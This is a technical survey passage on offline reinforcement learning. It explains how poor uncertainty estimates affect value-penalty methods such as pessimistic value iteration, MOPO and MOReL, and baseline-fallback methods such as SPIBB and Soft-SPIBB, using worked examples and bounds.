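# Robustness to poor uncertainty estimates in learning policies from logged data

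## Learning from logged data and the role of uncertainty estimates

Offline policy learning, or offline reinforcement learning, is the branch of machine learning that trains a decision rule from a fixed set of recorded data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes what follows and adjusts. An offline method has only the record of how someone else acted, and it cannot try out actions of its own before the finished rule goes into use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as natural applications. In all three, people are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build, and careless experiments can hurt someone.

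Many offline methods use uncertainty estimates to determine how far a learned policy should depart from the recorded behaviour. For each possible decision, they estimate how far off the predicted outcome may be. With neural networks these estimates are often wrong, and researchers disagree about how to handle this.

### States, actions and values

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use medical treatment as an example, and it will serve for the notation. The state s is what the record shows about a patient at one moment, such as symptoms and test results. The action a is the test or treatment that the physician chose. The reward r scores what followed, say 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and the patient then passes into a new state s′. The logged dataset D is a long list of such steps (s, a, r, s′), and n(s,a) counts how often action a occurs in state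 s. (Real records leave out much that matters about a patient, so this is a simplification.)

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s. The physicians' own practice is the behaviour policy, π_b, which produced the data and is also the baseline that a new policy has to match. The return is the sum of rewards over a course of treatment, with rewards discounted by a further factor γ < 1 at each later step, and ρ(π) is the expected return of policy π. Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that a given policy would visit. If physicians rarely gave a certain drug to patients over eighty, coverage is poor for any policy that would give it to them.

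Most methods work through the value function Q. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on, and it satisfies a recursion:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′,a′) ], with a′ drawn from π in state s′.

The learner fits an estimate, Q̂, so that the two sides agree as closely as possible on the logged steps. It then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest Q̂, and repeats.

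### Why maximising an estimate picks out its errors

Even if Q̂ is right on average for every action, some of its estimates will be too high and others too low, and a rule that picks the action with the highest estimate will favour actions whose estimates are too high. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of either 0 or 1. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and every other action does so with probability 0.01. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others.

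About ten of the 999 poor actions will have succeeded on their only trial, so their observed average is exactly 1. The good action will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 trials, so its average is slightly lower. A learner that picks the highest average will therefore nearly always choose an action that succeeds one time in a hundred. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, occurs here without a neural network, and more data on the good action would not prevent it.

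Buckman and colleagues concede that the example looks contrived but argue that ordinary problems resemble it. Choosing one action out of a thousand is like choosing one policy out of all possible policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states, and the data usually come from a handful of similar policies. They also prove a bound on the resulting loss, and a single large overestimate is enough to raise that bound.

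Problems with many steps add a second mechanism. The recursion uses the value of the next action a′, which the learner's current policy chooses and which the physicians may never have tried in that state. If Q̂ is far too high there, the error enters the training target for the preceding step and spreads backwards. Levine and colleagues point out that the policy is trained to choose exactly such actions. They reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which the policy's return first rose with training and then fell sharply as the learned values became increasingly inaccurate. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

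An online learner tends to correct its overestimates, because it tries the overrated action, sees a poor result and lowers the estimate. An offline learner cannot do this before deployment, and correction may be slow even then. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives two reasons. Developers often install a policy on many independent devices at once and cannot patch them quickly. In crop management or clinical tests, the outcome of a decision may also take several years to become known. A bad update can therefore stay in force for a long time and cause loss of trust or irreversible damage.

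### Counting as the model case

What went wrong with the thousand actions is that the learner treated an average of one trial like an average of 10,000. An uncertainty estimate u(s,a) supplies the missing information. In the simplest case it depends only on the count:

u(s,a) = c / √n(s,a)

Four times as much data halves the uncertainty. The constant c can come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard inequality about averages. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) derives c = V_max √(2 ln(2|S||A|/δ)) for the value of the behaviour policy. Here V_max is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails for at least one state-action pair.

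For the thousand actions, with δ = 0.05, c is about 4.6. The good action then has an uncertainty of 0.046 and each of the others 4.6. Subtracting these from the observed averages leaves about 0.94 for the good action and −3.6 for a poor one that got lucky, so the good action ranks well ahead. As a forecast, −3.6 is absurd, since no action can give a reward below 0. Bounds of this type hold for the worst case and are usually much too wide, so practitioners tend to set c by hand. In their experiments, Buckman and colleagues combined all such constants into one tunable weight.

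Counts are of little use when states include many detailed measurements. No two patients have exactly the same age, blood pressure and laboratory values, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the same problem in online learning, where counts in large problems stay at zero almost everywhere. One remedy is the pseudocount, which *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as behaving like a count but remaining meaningful when no state ever recurs. It is typically larger for states that resemble those in the data, so it depends on how resemblance is measured. Nadjahi and colleagues used plain geometric distance in a small navigation task, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a patient's history.

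Besides counting, linear regression also gives reliable uncertainty estimates when the value is a weighted sum of known features φ(s,a). The uncertainty for each pair is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the logged steps. When each pair has its own feature, this reduces to a constant divided by √(n(s,a)+1), the counting formula with one extra observation. Jiang and Xie note that pointwise uncertainty of this kind is difficult to obtain much beyond the linear case. A common shortcut uses the last layer of a trained neural network as φ, but this loses the guarantee. The other usual choice is an ensemble, in which several networks learn the same task and the spread of their predictions serves as u(s,a).

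### Calibration, scale error and ranking error

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated when actual errors match its stated widths. If u(s,a) is meant as a 90 per cent bound, the true value should lie within u(s,a) of Q̂(s,a) in 90 per cent of cases. (The word also applies to value predictions themselves. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires that, among states with similar predicted values, the predictions agree on average with the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.)

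An estimator can pass a 90 per cent test and still be useless if each record counts as a case. Suppose an estimator is correct for the good action among the thousand and assigns zero uncertainty to all the others. It is right for 10,000 of the 10,999 records, or 91 per cent, but maximisation will pick from the actions it gets wrong.

Levine and colleagues make a related point about why uncertainty estimates have worked well in exploration, where an online learner deliberately tries the actions it has the most uncertain estimates for, but less well offline. Exploration only requires the range of plausible values to include the good behaviour, however much bad behaviour it also includes. Offline, the estimate has to show how far Q̂ can be trusted at each point, which they consider a much more demanding requirement. If the range is too wide, it blocks learning, and if it is too narrow, the policy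 can exploit actions outside the data.

Miscalibration is less serious when it is only a scale error, meaning that every uncertainty estimate is too large or too small by the same factor. If a method scores actions by Q̂(s,a) − α u(s,a), adjusting α, which controls its caution, can correct this error completely. In the thousand-action example, if all the widths shrink by a factor of 1,000, the method with α = 1 again chooses the lucky poor action. Setting α to 1,000 restores the original decision.

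In a ranking error, the estimates put state-action pairs in the wrong order. If the two widths are swapped, so that the good action has 4.6 and the lucky one 0.046, their scores become 0.99 − 4.6α and 1 − 0.046α, and the lucky action scores higher for every α ≥ 0. Some ranking errors are harmless because the misplaced actions would not have been chosen anyway. Unlike a penalty, a method that copies the behaviour policy wherever uncertainty is high can also be made safe by raising its caution setting until it copies everywhere, although it then learns nothing.

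Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a possible source of ranking errors. Data are especially scarce where the behaviour policy systematically avoided an action, and ensembles often confuse this scarcity with randomness in the outcomes. An ensemble could then assign more uncertainty to a common treatment with erratic results than to one that physicians hardly ever used.

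Even an error purely of scale is easy to fix only if the right setting is known, and learning offline allows no trial run to find it. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) notes that the same ensemble disagreement, such as 0.5, can mean high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another. The method divides the disagreement by a single number computed from held-out data, which can correct the scale but leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. Without that division, the score on one simulated hopping task fell from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the comparison rests on one training run and the full method averages 101.6 on the same task elsewhere in the paper.

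### Safe policy improvement and the design goal

The usual standard for a new policy is relative to the old one. Safe policy improvement means returning a policy π that, with high probability, performs no worse than the behaviour policy, up to a stated margin. Laroche and colleagues write the condition as

P( ρ(π,M) ≥ ρ(π_b,M) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where M ranges over the environments that the data leave possible, each weighted by its probability given D. The margin ζ is the loss one is prepared to accept, and 1 − δ is the confidence. In the treatment example, leaving discounting aside, ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 would mean 95 per cent confidence that the recovery rate falls by no more than two percentage points.

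The condition applies to the average over patients, so a policy can meet it and still harm some group. An exact copy of the behaviour policy meets it trivially, so Laroche and colleagues treat it as a constraint and look for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy it.

Checking the constraint still requires an uncertainty estimate, because the check depends on how wrong the method's model of the environment could be. When there are few states, counts from the data can support a proof of safety. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical safety guarantee when it uses neural networks, and they rely on experiments instead.

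A method should therefore gain from uncertainty estimates when they are good, and do little worse than the behaviour policy when they are bad. Either goal is easy to meet alone; copying the behaviour policy, for example, meets the second but gains nothing from good estimates. At the other extreme, Nadjahi and colleagues trained an ordinary deep Q-learning algorithm, with no caution built in, on 10,000 logged steps of a simulated helicopter task. Its average return was 0.22, but in the worst tenth of training runs the average was −1, the reward for an episode that ends because the helicopter exceeds its speed limit.

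Researchers have proposed several ways to learn cautiously from logged data. A value penalty subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty estimate from the estimated value, which favours actions whose value is high even under pessimistic assumptions. Laroche and colleagues use baseline bootstrapping, which keeps the behaviour policy's choices wherever data are scarce and optimises only the rest. Other methods build caution into training without explicit uncertainty estimates, for example by holding the policy close to the logged actions or by lowering the values of actions missing from the data. High-confidence policy improvement accepts a new policy only if a lower bound on its performance, computed from logged data, is high enough. Another option is to improve the uncertainty estimates themselves, which may already be better than the theory suggests. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based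 Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that some existing penalties capture the true errors of learned models surprisingly well.

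## The case for penalising uncertain actions

The mathematical case for a value penalty is strong, and most of it dates from 2020. It depends on a condition that researchers can prove for counts and linear models but have struggled to prove for neural networks.

### Why overestimates do more damage than underestimates

Buckman and colleagues begin with a problem more general than reinforcement learning. Someone must choose an option x to maximise an objective f, but has only an estimate f̂ to go by. Call the best option x* and the option with the highest estimate x̂. Their Theorem 1 bounds the regret, meaning the value lost by choosing x̂:

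f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ inf_x { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + sup_x { f̂(x) − f(x) }

Here inf_x and sup_x stand for the smallest and largest values that the expression in braces takes over all options.

For any option x, the regret is the sum of f(x*) − f̂(x), f̂(x) − f̂(x̂) and f̂(x̂) − f(x̂). The second difference is never positive, because x̂ has the highest estimate. The third is the overestimate of the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate. Since this holds for every x, the regret is at most the smallest value of f(x*) − f̂(x) plus the largest overestimate. No tighter bound holds in general.

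Underestimates affect only the inf term, which is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated. Overestimates affect the sup term, which ranges over every option, including terrible ones. In the example with 1,000 actions, the inf term is close to zero because 10,000 trials give an accurate estimate of the good action's value. The lucky poor actions have an average of 1 and a true value of 0.01, so the sup term is 0.99, and the learner actually loses 0.98. Most of the other poor actions have an average of 0, which is slightly too low, but those errors do not add to the loss.

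It therefore makes sense to accept more underestimation in exchange for less overestimation, and a value penalty does this. The penalty has to vary between options, however, because subtracting the same constant from all of them leaves the choice unchanged. In the bound, the inf term then rises by as much as the sup term falls.

### The bound for penalised policies

In offline policy learning, the options are policies and the objective is the expected return ρ(π). Errors accumulate over a course of treatment, so Buckman and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty of a single step, u(s,a), from the value uncertainty μ(π), which is the discounted sum of the single-step uncertainties expected under π. With γ = 0.99, an uncertainty of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1.

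What they call an uncertainty-aware method evaluates a policy with the ordinary recursion, but subtracts a penalty at each step:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r̂(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − α u(s,a) ]

The average reward r̂ and the transition frequencies P̂ come from the data, and α lies between 0 and 1. Solving the recursion gives the ordinary estimate of the policy's return minus α μ(π). If μ(π) really does bound the error of the ordinary estimate, Theorem 1 becomes, with high probability,

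regret ≤ inf_π { [ρ(π*) − ρ(π)] + (1 + α) μ(π) } + (1 − α) sup_π μ(π)

With α = 0 there is no penalty, and the bound is small only if the data determine the value of every policy, which Buckman and colleagues consider rare in real tasks. With α = 1 the sup term disappears, and the data need only be informative about one good policy. The bound is lowest at α = 1, although Buckman and colleagues note that the best setting is generally between 0 and 1.

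They also compare this with imitation, which copies the recorded behaviour. Suppose a dataset contains a few records from expert physicians and many in which treatments were random. An imitator copies the mixture and gets worse as random records accumulate. An uncertainty-aware method should keep behaving much like the experts, since the extra records don't make the experts' choices look worse or less certain.

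### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turned the idea into an algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between 0 and 1. Pessimistic value iteration starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, and then subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s,a):

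Q̂_h(s,a) = Ê[ r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) ] − Γ_h(s,a)

The algorithm clips the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can yield. It then chooses the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state and passes that action's value back to step h − 1 as V̂_h. The penalty is the exploration bonus that online methods add, with its sign reversed. In linear problems it is β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the uncertainty formula for linear regression multiplied by a constant β.

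Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

ρ(π*) − ρ(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h,a_h) ]

Jiang and Xie give the reasoning for the case of a single state. Let L(a) be the estimate for action a minus its penalty Γ(a), so that L(a) lies below the true value. The chosen action has the highest L, so its true value is at least L(a*), where a* is the best action. L(a*) is at most 2Γ(a*) below the true value of a*, so the loss is at most 2Γ(a*). In the thousand-action example, this limit is 2 × 0.046, or about 0.09, regardless of the uncertainty about the other 999 actions.

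The same holds over many steps, because the expectation in the bound is only over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. Without pessimism, the guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy under consideration, and sometimes no dataset can cover them all well. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every path is a different policy. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, so in any dataset at least one path has no more than a millionth of the data.

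With pessimism, the data need to cover only one policy well. That policy need not be optimal, because the uncertainty about any policy limits how much worse the learner can do than that policy. If the records cover a good treatment plan thoroughly but barely cover the best one, the learner still has a useful guarantee relative to the good plan.

Jin and colleagues allow the recorded actions to follow any rule, even an adversarial one, provided the outcomes come from the environment in which the new policy will be used. The new policy doesn't have to resemble the one that produced the data. In linear problems with good coverage of the optimal policy, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded trajectories. They also show that in the worst case no method can improve on their bound by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

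Pessimism cannot make up for missing coverage, though. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes coverage as something an offline learner is given and cannot improve. If the data lack something the target policy requires, no amount of such data guarantees an improvement without further assumptions.

### When the penalty does not bound the error

The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration requires that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty Γ_h(s,a) is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step simultaneously. A penalty that is large enough only on average, or only on most of the logged records, does not meet this requirement.

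Jin and colleagues prove the premise for linear problems when β is large enough, but their formula for β contains a constant c whose value they do not specify. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) reports that the method is highly sensitive to c in a toy example, and that many pessimistic methods depend heavily on how tight their uncertainty estimates are. Jiang and Xie note that in large problems, the obvious error bound for a policy's value depends on how well the data cover that policy, which generally cannot be calculated because it depends on the environment's unknown dynamics.

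Buckman and colleagues state their result for valid uncertainty functions only, but the same steps show what happens when the penalty is wrong. Let μ(π) be a valid bound on the error of the ordinary estimate, and let û(π) be the total penalty that the method actually subtracts. The penalised estimate can then fall below the true return by at most μ(π) + û(π), and exceed it by at most μ(π) − û(π). Substituting both into Theorem 1 gives

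regret ≤ inf_π { [ρ(π*) − ρ(π)] + μ(π) + û(π) } + sup_π { μ(π) − û(π) }

If û = αμ, this bound reduces to the earlier one. Penalties that are too small can now loosen the bound much more than penalties that are too large. If all penalties are three times too large, the sup term is not positive, and the inf term contains 4μ(π) instead of 2μ(π). This is a modest increase if the data cover some good policy well. If all penalties are three times too small, the sup term is two thirds of the largest μ(π) among all policies, which can be very large. Someone unsure of the scale should therefore prefer a larger penalty.

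Ranking errors are worse because a single policy with a large μ(π) and a penalty close to zero can dominate the bound, no matter how accurate the penalties on all the other policies are.

In the thousand-action example, no error can exceed 1, so μ can be 1 for each poor action and 0.046 for the good one. With accurate penalties the bound is 0.09. If the estimator mistakes one poor action for a well-known one and gives it a penalty of 0.046, the sup term rises to 0.954 and the bound to 1.05. The largest possible loss is 0.98, so this bound guarantees nothing. As with the swapped widths earlier, changing α does not lower the bound, because the good action and the misjudged one carry equal penalties.

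This is a worst case, and the actual risk from one misjudged action is small. The learner chooses that action only if it succeeded on its single trial, which happens one time in a hundred. With 69 misjudged actions, the probability that at least one succeeded reaches a half. A learner that searches through an exponential number of policies has many more chances to find one that looks good by chance. The danger is greatest when the actions with inflated values also have penalties that are too small.

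### Robust models and adjusted rewards

Several methods apply the penalty to a learned model of the environment. The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) estimates the transition probabilities from data and uses an error function e(s,a) to bound the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities.

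In a robust MDP, all transition probabilities within that distance count as possible. The learner evaluates each policy under the least favourable ones and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. If the true probabilities are within that distance, a policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its real return.

The reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP) is easier to solve. It keeps the estimated transitions and lowers the rewards instead:

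r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − [γ R_max / (1 − γ)] e(s,a)

R_max is the largest possible reward. No state can be worth more than R_max/(1 − γ), so an error of e(s,a) in the transition probabilities can change the expected value of the next state by at most e(s,a) times that amount. A policy's return in the adjusted model is therefore also a lower bound on its true return. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) had already proposed the same adjustment.

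In their last step, both methods return the new policy only if its lower bound exceeds the baseline's highest return in any permitted model. Otherwise, they return the baseline. If e(s,a) is valid, the returned policy is never worse than the baseline.

The price is a great deal of caution. When e(s,a) comes from counts, Petrik and colleagues use

e(s,a) = √( (2/n(s,a)) ln(|S||A| 2^|S| / δ) )

In a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, e(s,a) is still about 0.40 after 1,000 observations of a state-action pair. The adjustment then subtracts roughly 7.5 times the largest possible reward. If the constant is made small enough for practical use, the proof no longer applies.

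RaMDP is the more conservative of the two. Buckman and colleagues describe penalised methods as equivalent to solving a robust MDP, but for this adjustment Petrik and colleagues prove only that the return in the adjusted model is never higher than the worst-case return in the robust MDP. The adjustment in effect assumes that a wrong transition can always reduce the return by as much as the value of the best state in the whole problem.

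Even the robust MDP can reject an obvious improvement. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the only uncertain transitions affect the baseline and a better policy alike. The better policy earns 11 and the baseline 10 if those transitions turn out well, and −9 and −10 if they turn out badly. The better policy earns 1 more in both cases, but the test compares its worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and keeps the baseline. Comparing the policies under the same transitions would avoid this, but Petrik and colleagues prove that the resulting optimisation is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for solving it exactly in general.

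### MOPO and MOReL

Two methods from 2020 extended penalties to neural networks. Both train an ensemble of networks to predict what happens after each action, then train a policy inside the learned model.

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) lowers the predicted reward in proportion to an uncertainty estimate u(s,a), much as RaMDP does. Each network predicts a best guess for the next state and a range around it, and MOPO uses the width of the widest range as u(s,a). A caution parameter λ controls the weight of the penalty.

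MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning) classifies a state-action pair as unknown if the predictions of the networks in its ensemble differ by more than a threshold. A simulated trajectory that reaches an unknown pair stops there with a large negative reward. Pairs below the threshold receive no penalty, so a policy can exploit any pair that the ensemble wrongly classifies as known.

Buckman and colleagues observe that both methods solve the same penalised recursion as their own uncertainty-aware family, so their bound would justify both, but only if the ensemble's estimates bound the error. They think ensembles lack a good theoretical motivation for this purpose.

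### Staying close to the data as a special case

Buckman and colleagues call a method proximal if it penalises a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. They argue that these methods are value penalties with the crudest possible uncertainty function.

To see this, split μ(π) into the uncertainty of the recorded behaviour and the additional uncertainty that π incurs by choosing actions with different probabilities. The first part is the same for every π, so it has no effect on which policy is best. For the second part, suppose nothing is known about u(s,a) except that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The error of one step is then at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return, and the value uncertainty is at most 1/(1 − γ)². Substituting these limits leaves, in each state, a penalty of

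α TV(π, π̂_b) / (1 − γ)²

where π̂_b is the behaviour policy as it appears in the data. TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that π moves from some actions to others.

Under such a penalty, switching to another action is penalised equally whether the data contain two trials of it or two million, so the method may never find the optimal policy. Any tighter limit that is still valid gives a better guarantee than the crude one. Buckman and colleagues concluded that research should not focus on proximal methods and predicted that neural uncertainty estimates would make these methods obsolete. Their list of proximal methods includes baseline bootstrapping and conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

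Baseline bootstrapping fits the description poorly, because it uses counts to decide where to copy the behaviour policy. The argument itself is also open to question, because the crude uncertainty function is valid, meaning that it never underestimates the error, while a learned one may not be. A learned estimate improves the guarantee only if it is valid too. If it is not, the term sup_π { μ(π) − û(π) } can weaken the guarantee by more than the greater precision strengthens it.

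Proximal methods only partly share this advantage. If α is at least 1 − γ, the penalty for moving any probability to another action is at least as large as the possible gain, so the method copies the data. With γ = 0.99, this happens whenever α is at least 0.01. To learn anything, a proximal method must use a smaller α, for which the proof no longer rules out overestimation. Buckman and colleagues object that choosing α well would require trial runs, but the same objection applies to a value penalty of unknown scale.

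They acknowledged that their preferred methods were far from practical use. They wrote that, in 2020, the crude uncertainty function was the only one anybody could implement for neural networks. Counts lose their meaning in neural networks because training on one state also changes the values of others, and they judged none of the existing estimation techniques principled enough to replace counts. Their pseudocode for a neural version leaves the uncertainty function unspecified, and they ran only proximal pessimistic methods in their own neural network experiments.

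## The case for falling back on the logged behaviour

Tuning α cannot protect a value penalty from a serious ranking error. The fallback approach leaves the estimated values alone and uses uncertainty only to limit how far the new policy can depart from the old one. Its supporters argue that poor uncertainty estimates then do less damage, which is true with some qualifications.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

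Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, starts from counts. The user sets a threshold N∧, and every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records goes into a set of rarely seen pairs. The method also needs the behaviour policy π_b itself. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. Build a model of the environment from the average rewards and transition frequencies in the data.
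2. Compute Q̂ for the current policy in that model.
3. In each state, give every rarely seen action exactly the probability that π_b gives it, and put all the remaining probability on the well-observed action with the highest Q̂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 3 with a state in which four actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The behaviour policy chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain too few trials of the first and fourth. SPIBB leaves those two at 0.1 and 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.7 to the third action. The fourth action has the highest estimated value, but SPIBB does not raise its probability because the estimate rests on too little data.

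The same restriction limits how far errors spread through the recursion. Write s′ for the next state and call its actions rare or common according to the threshold. The training target for a logged step is then

y = r + γ Σ_{rare a′} π_b(a′|s′) Q̂(s′,a′) + γ [ Σ_{common a′} π_b(a′|s′) ] max_{common a′} Q̂(s′,a′)

If physicians chose an action one time in a hundred, its inflated estimate gets a weight of 0.01 in the target, whereas ordinary Q-learning would give it full weight whenever it was the highest estimate. This form of the method needs no explicit model, so Laroche and colleagues could also use it with a neural network, replacing counts with pseudocounts.

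They also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. In the example with four actions, the variant drops the first action, which has the lowest estimate, and gives the third a probability of 0.8. The variant has no safety guarantee, because a low estimate from little data may also be wrong, but it was usually the safer version in their tests. Behaviour policies tend to choose better-than-average actions, so the actions they rarely choose are often bad.

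### How much the guarantee is worth

Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy π is worse than the behaviour policy by no more than

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] √( (2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − [ ρ(π,M̂) − ρ(π_b,M̂) ]

where M̂ is the model built from the data. The last bracket is the improvement that the model predicts. It is never negative, because copying π_b everywhere is one of the permitted policies and π is the best of them in M̂.

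The proof treats each stretch of copied behaviour as part of one longer action, which begins with a well-observed choice and lasts until the next one. The argument requires that the baseline π_b collected the data, so that these stretches occur there in the right proportions. Each longer action then has at least N∧ examples, and the rarely seen pairs need no error bounds of their own. An earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues required many visits to every pair, which real datasets almost never provide. In SPIBB, N∧ is a setting, and the policy does not depart from the baseline on pairs with fewer than N∧ examples.

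The bound is very loose, however. The small navigation grid in Laroche and colleagues' experiments has 25 states and 4 actions. For a problem of that size, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the bound is 25.6. The factor 2^|S| contributes 17.3 of this, because the proof has to bound the error of a whole distribution over next states. Ignoring the predicted improvement, a margin of a tenth of the maximum return requires about 33 million visits to every state-action pair on which the policy may change.

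The experiments used thresholds of 5 to 20. At N∧ = 20 the error term is about 128 V_max, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 2V_max. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the policies that Laroche and colleagues trained, and the evidence that those policies are safe is experimental.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, ran into the same difficulty with a simulated boat that receives more reward the closer it floats to a waterfall, but starts again if it goes over. For this task, with 25 states and 5 actions, they calculated that guaranteeing a loss of at most 8 points required a threshold of 1,832,114 visits. (With their stated δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 2.1 million.) The baseline scored 29.5, so even this threshold would guarantee only 21.5, slightly more than the 20.7 scored by choosing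 actions at random. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because, with any reasonable amount of data, it would only have copied the baseline.

### A budget for changing the policy

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N∧ = 20, a pair with 19 records keeps its old probability and a pair with 20 can receive all the probability available. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, looks in each state for the policy with the highest estimated value that satisfies

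Σ_a û(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Moving probability m from action i to action j uses m[û(s,i) + û(s,j)] of the budget. A policy can therefore move a lot of probability between two well-known actions, or a little towards a poorly known one. If ε = 0, it copies the baseline. The original SPIBB is the special case in which û is infinite for rarely seen pairs and ε/2 for all others. The absolute changes in probability in a state never add up to more than 2, so changes to actions with û = ε/2 can never exceed the budget.

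Finding the best policy within the budget means solving a linear programme in each state. Nadjahi and colleagues also give a faster approximation, which repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of uncertainty, until the budget is used up.

They offered two safety theorems. In the first, a policy loses at most εV_max/(1 − γ) if it stays within the budget and looks at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the baseline's estimated values. The full algorithm does not guarantee the second condition, because it keeps updating Q̂ as the policy changes. The other theorem replaces that condition with the assumption that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a trajectory. On average, the uncertainty of the next pair under π_b must be at most κ times that of the current pair, for some κ < 1/γ.

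Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple problems. Suppose a state has a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If the first state has N visits, each end state has N/n on average, so the average uncertainty at the end states is at least √n times as large as at the first state. With γ = 0.95, two end states are enough to break the assumption, because √2 is greater than 1/0.95. Such cases are not unusual, because data usually thin out as trajectories branch. On the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption at any discount factor above 0.6.

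They repaired the method by restoring the condition that the policy look at least as good as the baseline in every state. Their version checks this by averaging the returns observed after each action in the data, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent returns. The loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest absolute return.

In the boat task G_max is 40, and a margin of 8 requires ε = 0.01. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the same algorithm for performance alone, they chose ε = 1, which by the formula allows a loss of 800 on a scale from 0 to 80. With ε = 0.01 and 5,000 recorded steps, the average over the worst 1 per cent of runs was 29.6, compared with 29.5 for the baseline. A million steps raised it to 32.1, or to 35.4 with a sharper inequality that takes the variance of the returns into account. The best possible policy scores 43.1. Soft-SPIBB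 can therefore be made provably safe, but with realistic amounts of data the safe version barely improves on the baseline.

### Deep-SPIBB

*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) extended the budget to problems with complex states, such as images, and a limited number of actions. Its method, deep-SPIBB, uses the data to learn the values Q̂, an estimate π̂_b of the behaviour policy, and an uncertainty û(s) for each state.

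The state uncertainty comes from an ensemble. On the logged states, each network learns to match a fixed random function of its own, up to some added noise. û(s) combines the average mismatch with its variation across the ensemble, and it should be larger in unfamiliar states, where the networks have had no practice. The uncertainty of a state-action pair is then

û(s,a) = û(s) / √π̂_b(a|s)

This follows from the counting formula. If n(s) is the number of visits to a state, then n(s,a) = n(s) π̂_b(a|s), and c/√n(s,a) equals c/√n(s) divided by √π̂_b(a|s). An action that physicians choose one time in a hundred in a state therefore has ten times the uncertainty of the state itself.

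Within a state, the order of the actions therefore depends on π̂_b alone, so the ensemble cannot get it wrong. If û(s) is half as large as it should be, the effect is the same as doubling ε for all the actions in that state. The ensemble can still rank states wrongly. If it assigns too little uncertainty to an unfamiliar state, the policy has too much freedom once it gets there. With a penalised method, which adds up uncertainty along the trajectory, the underestimate can also draw the policy to that state in the first place.

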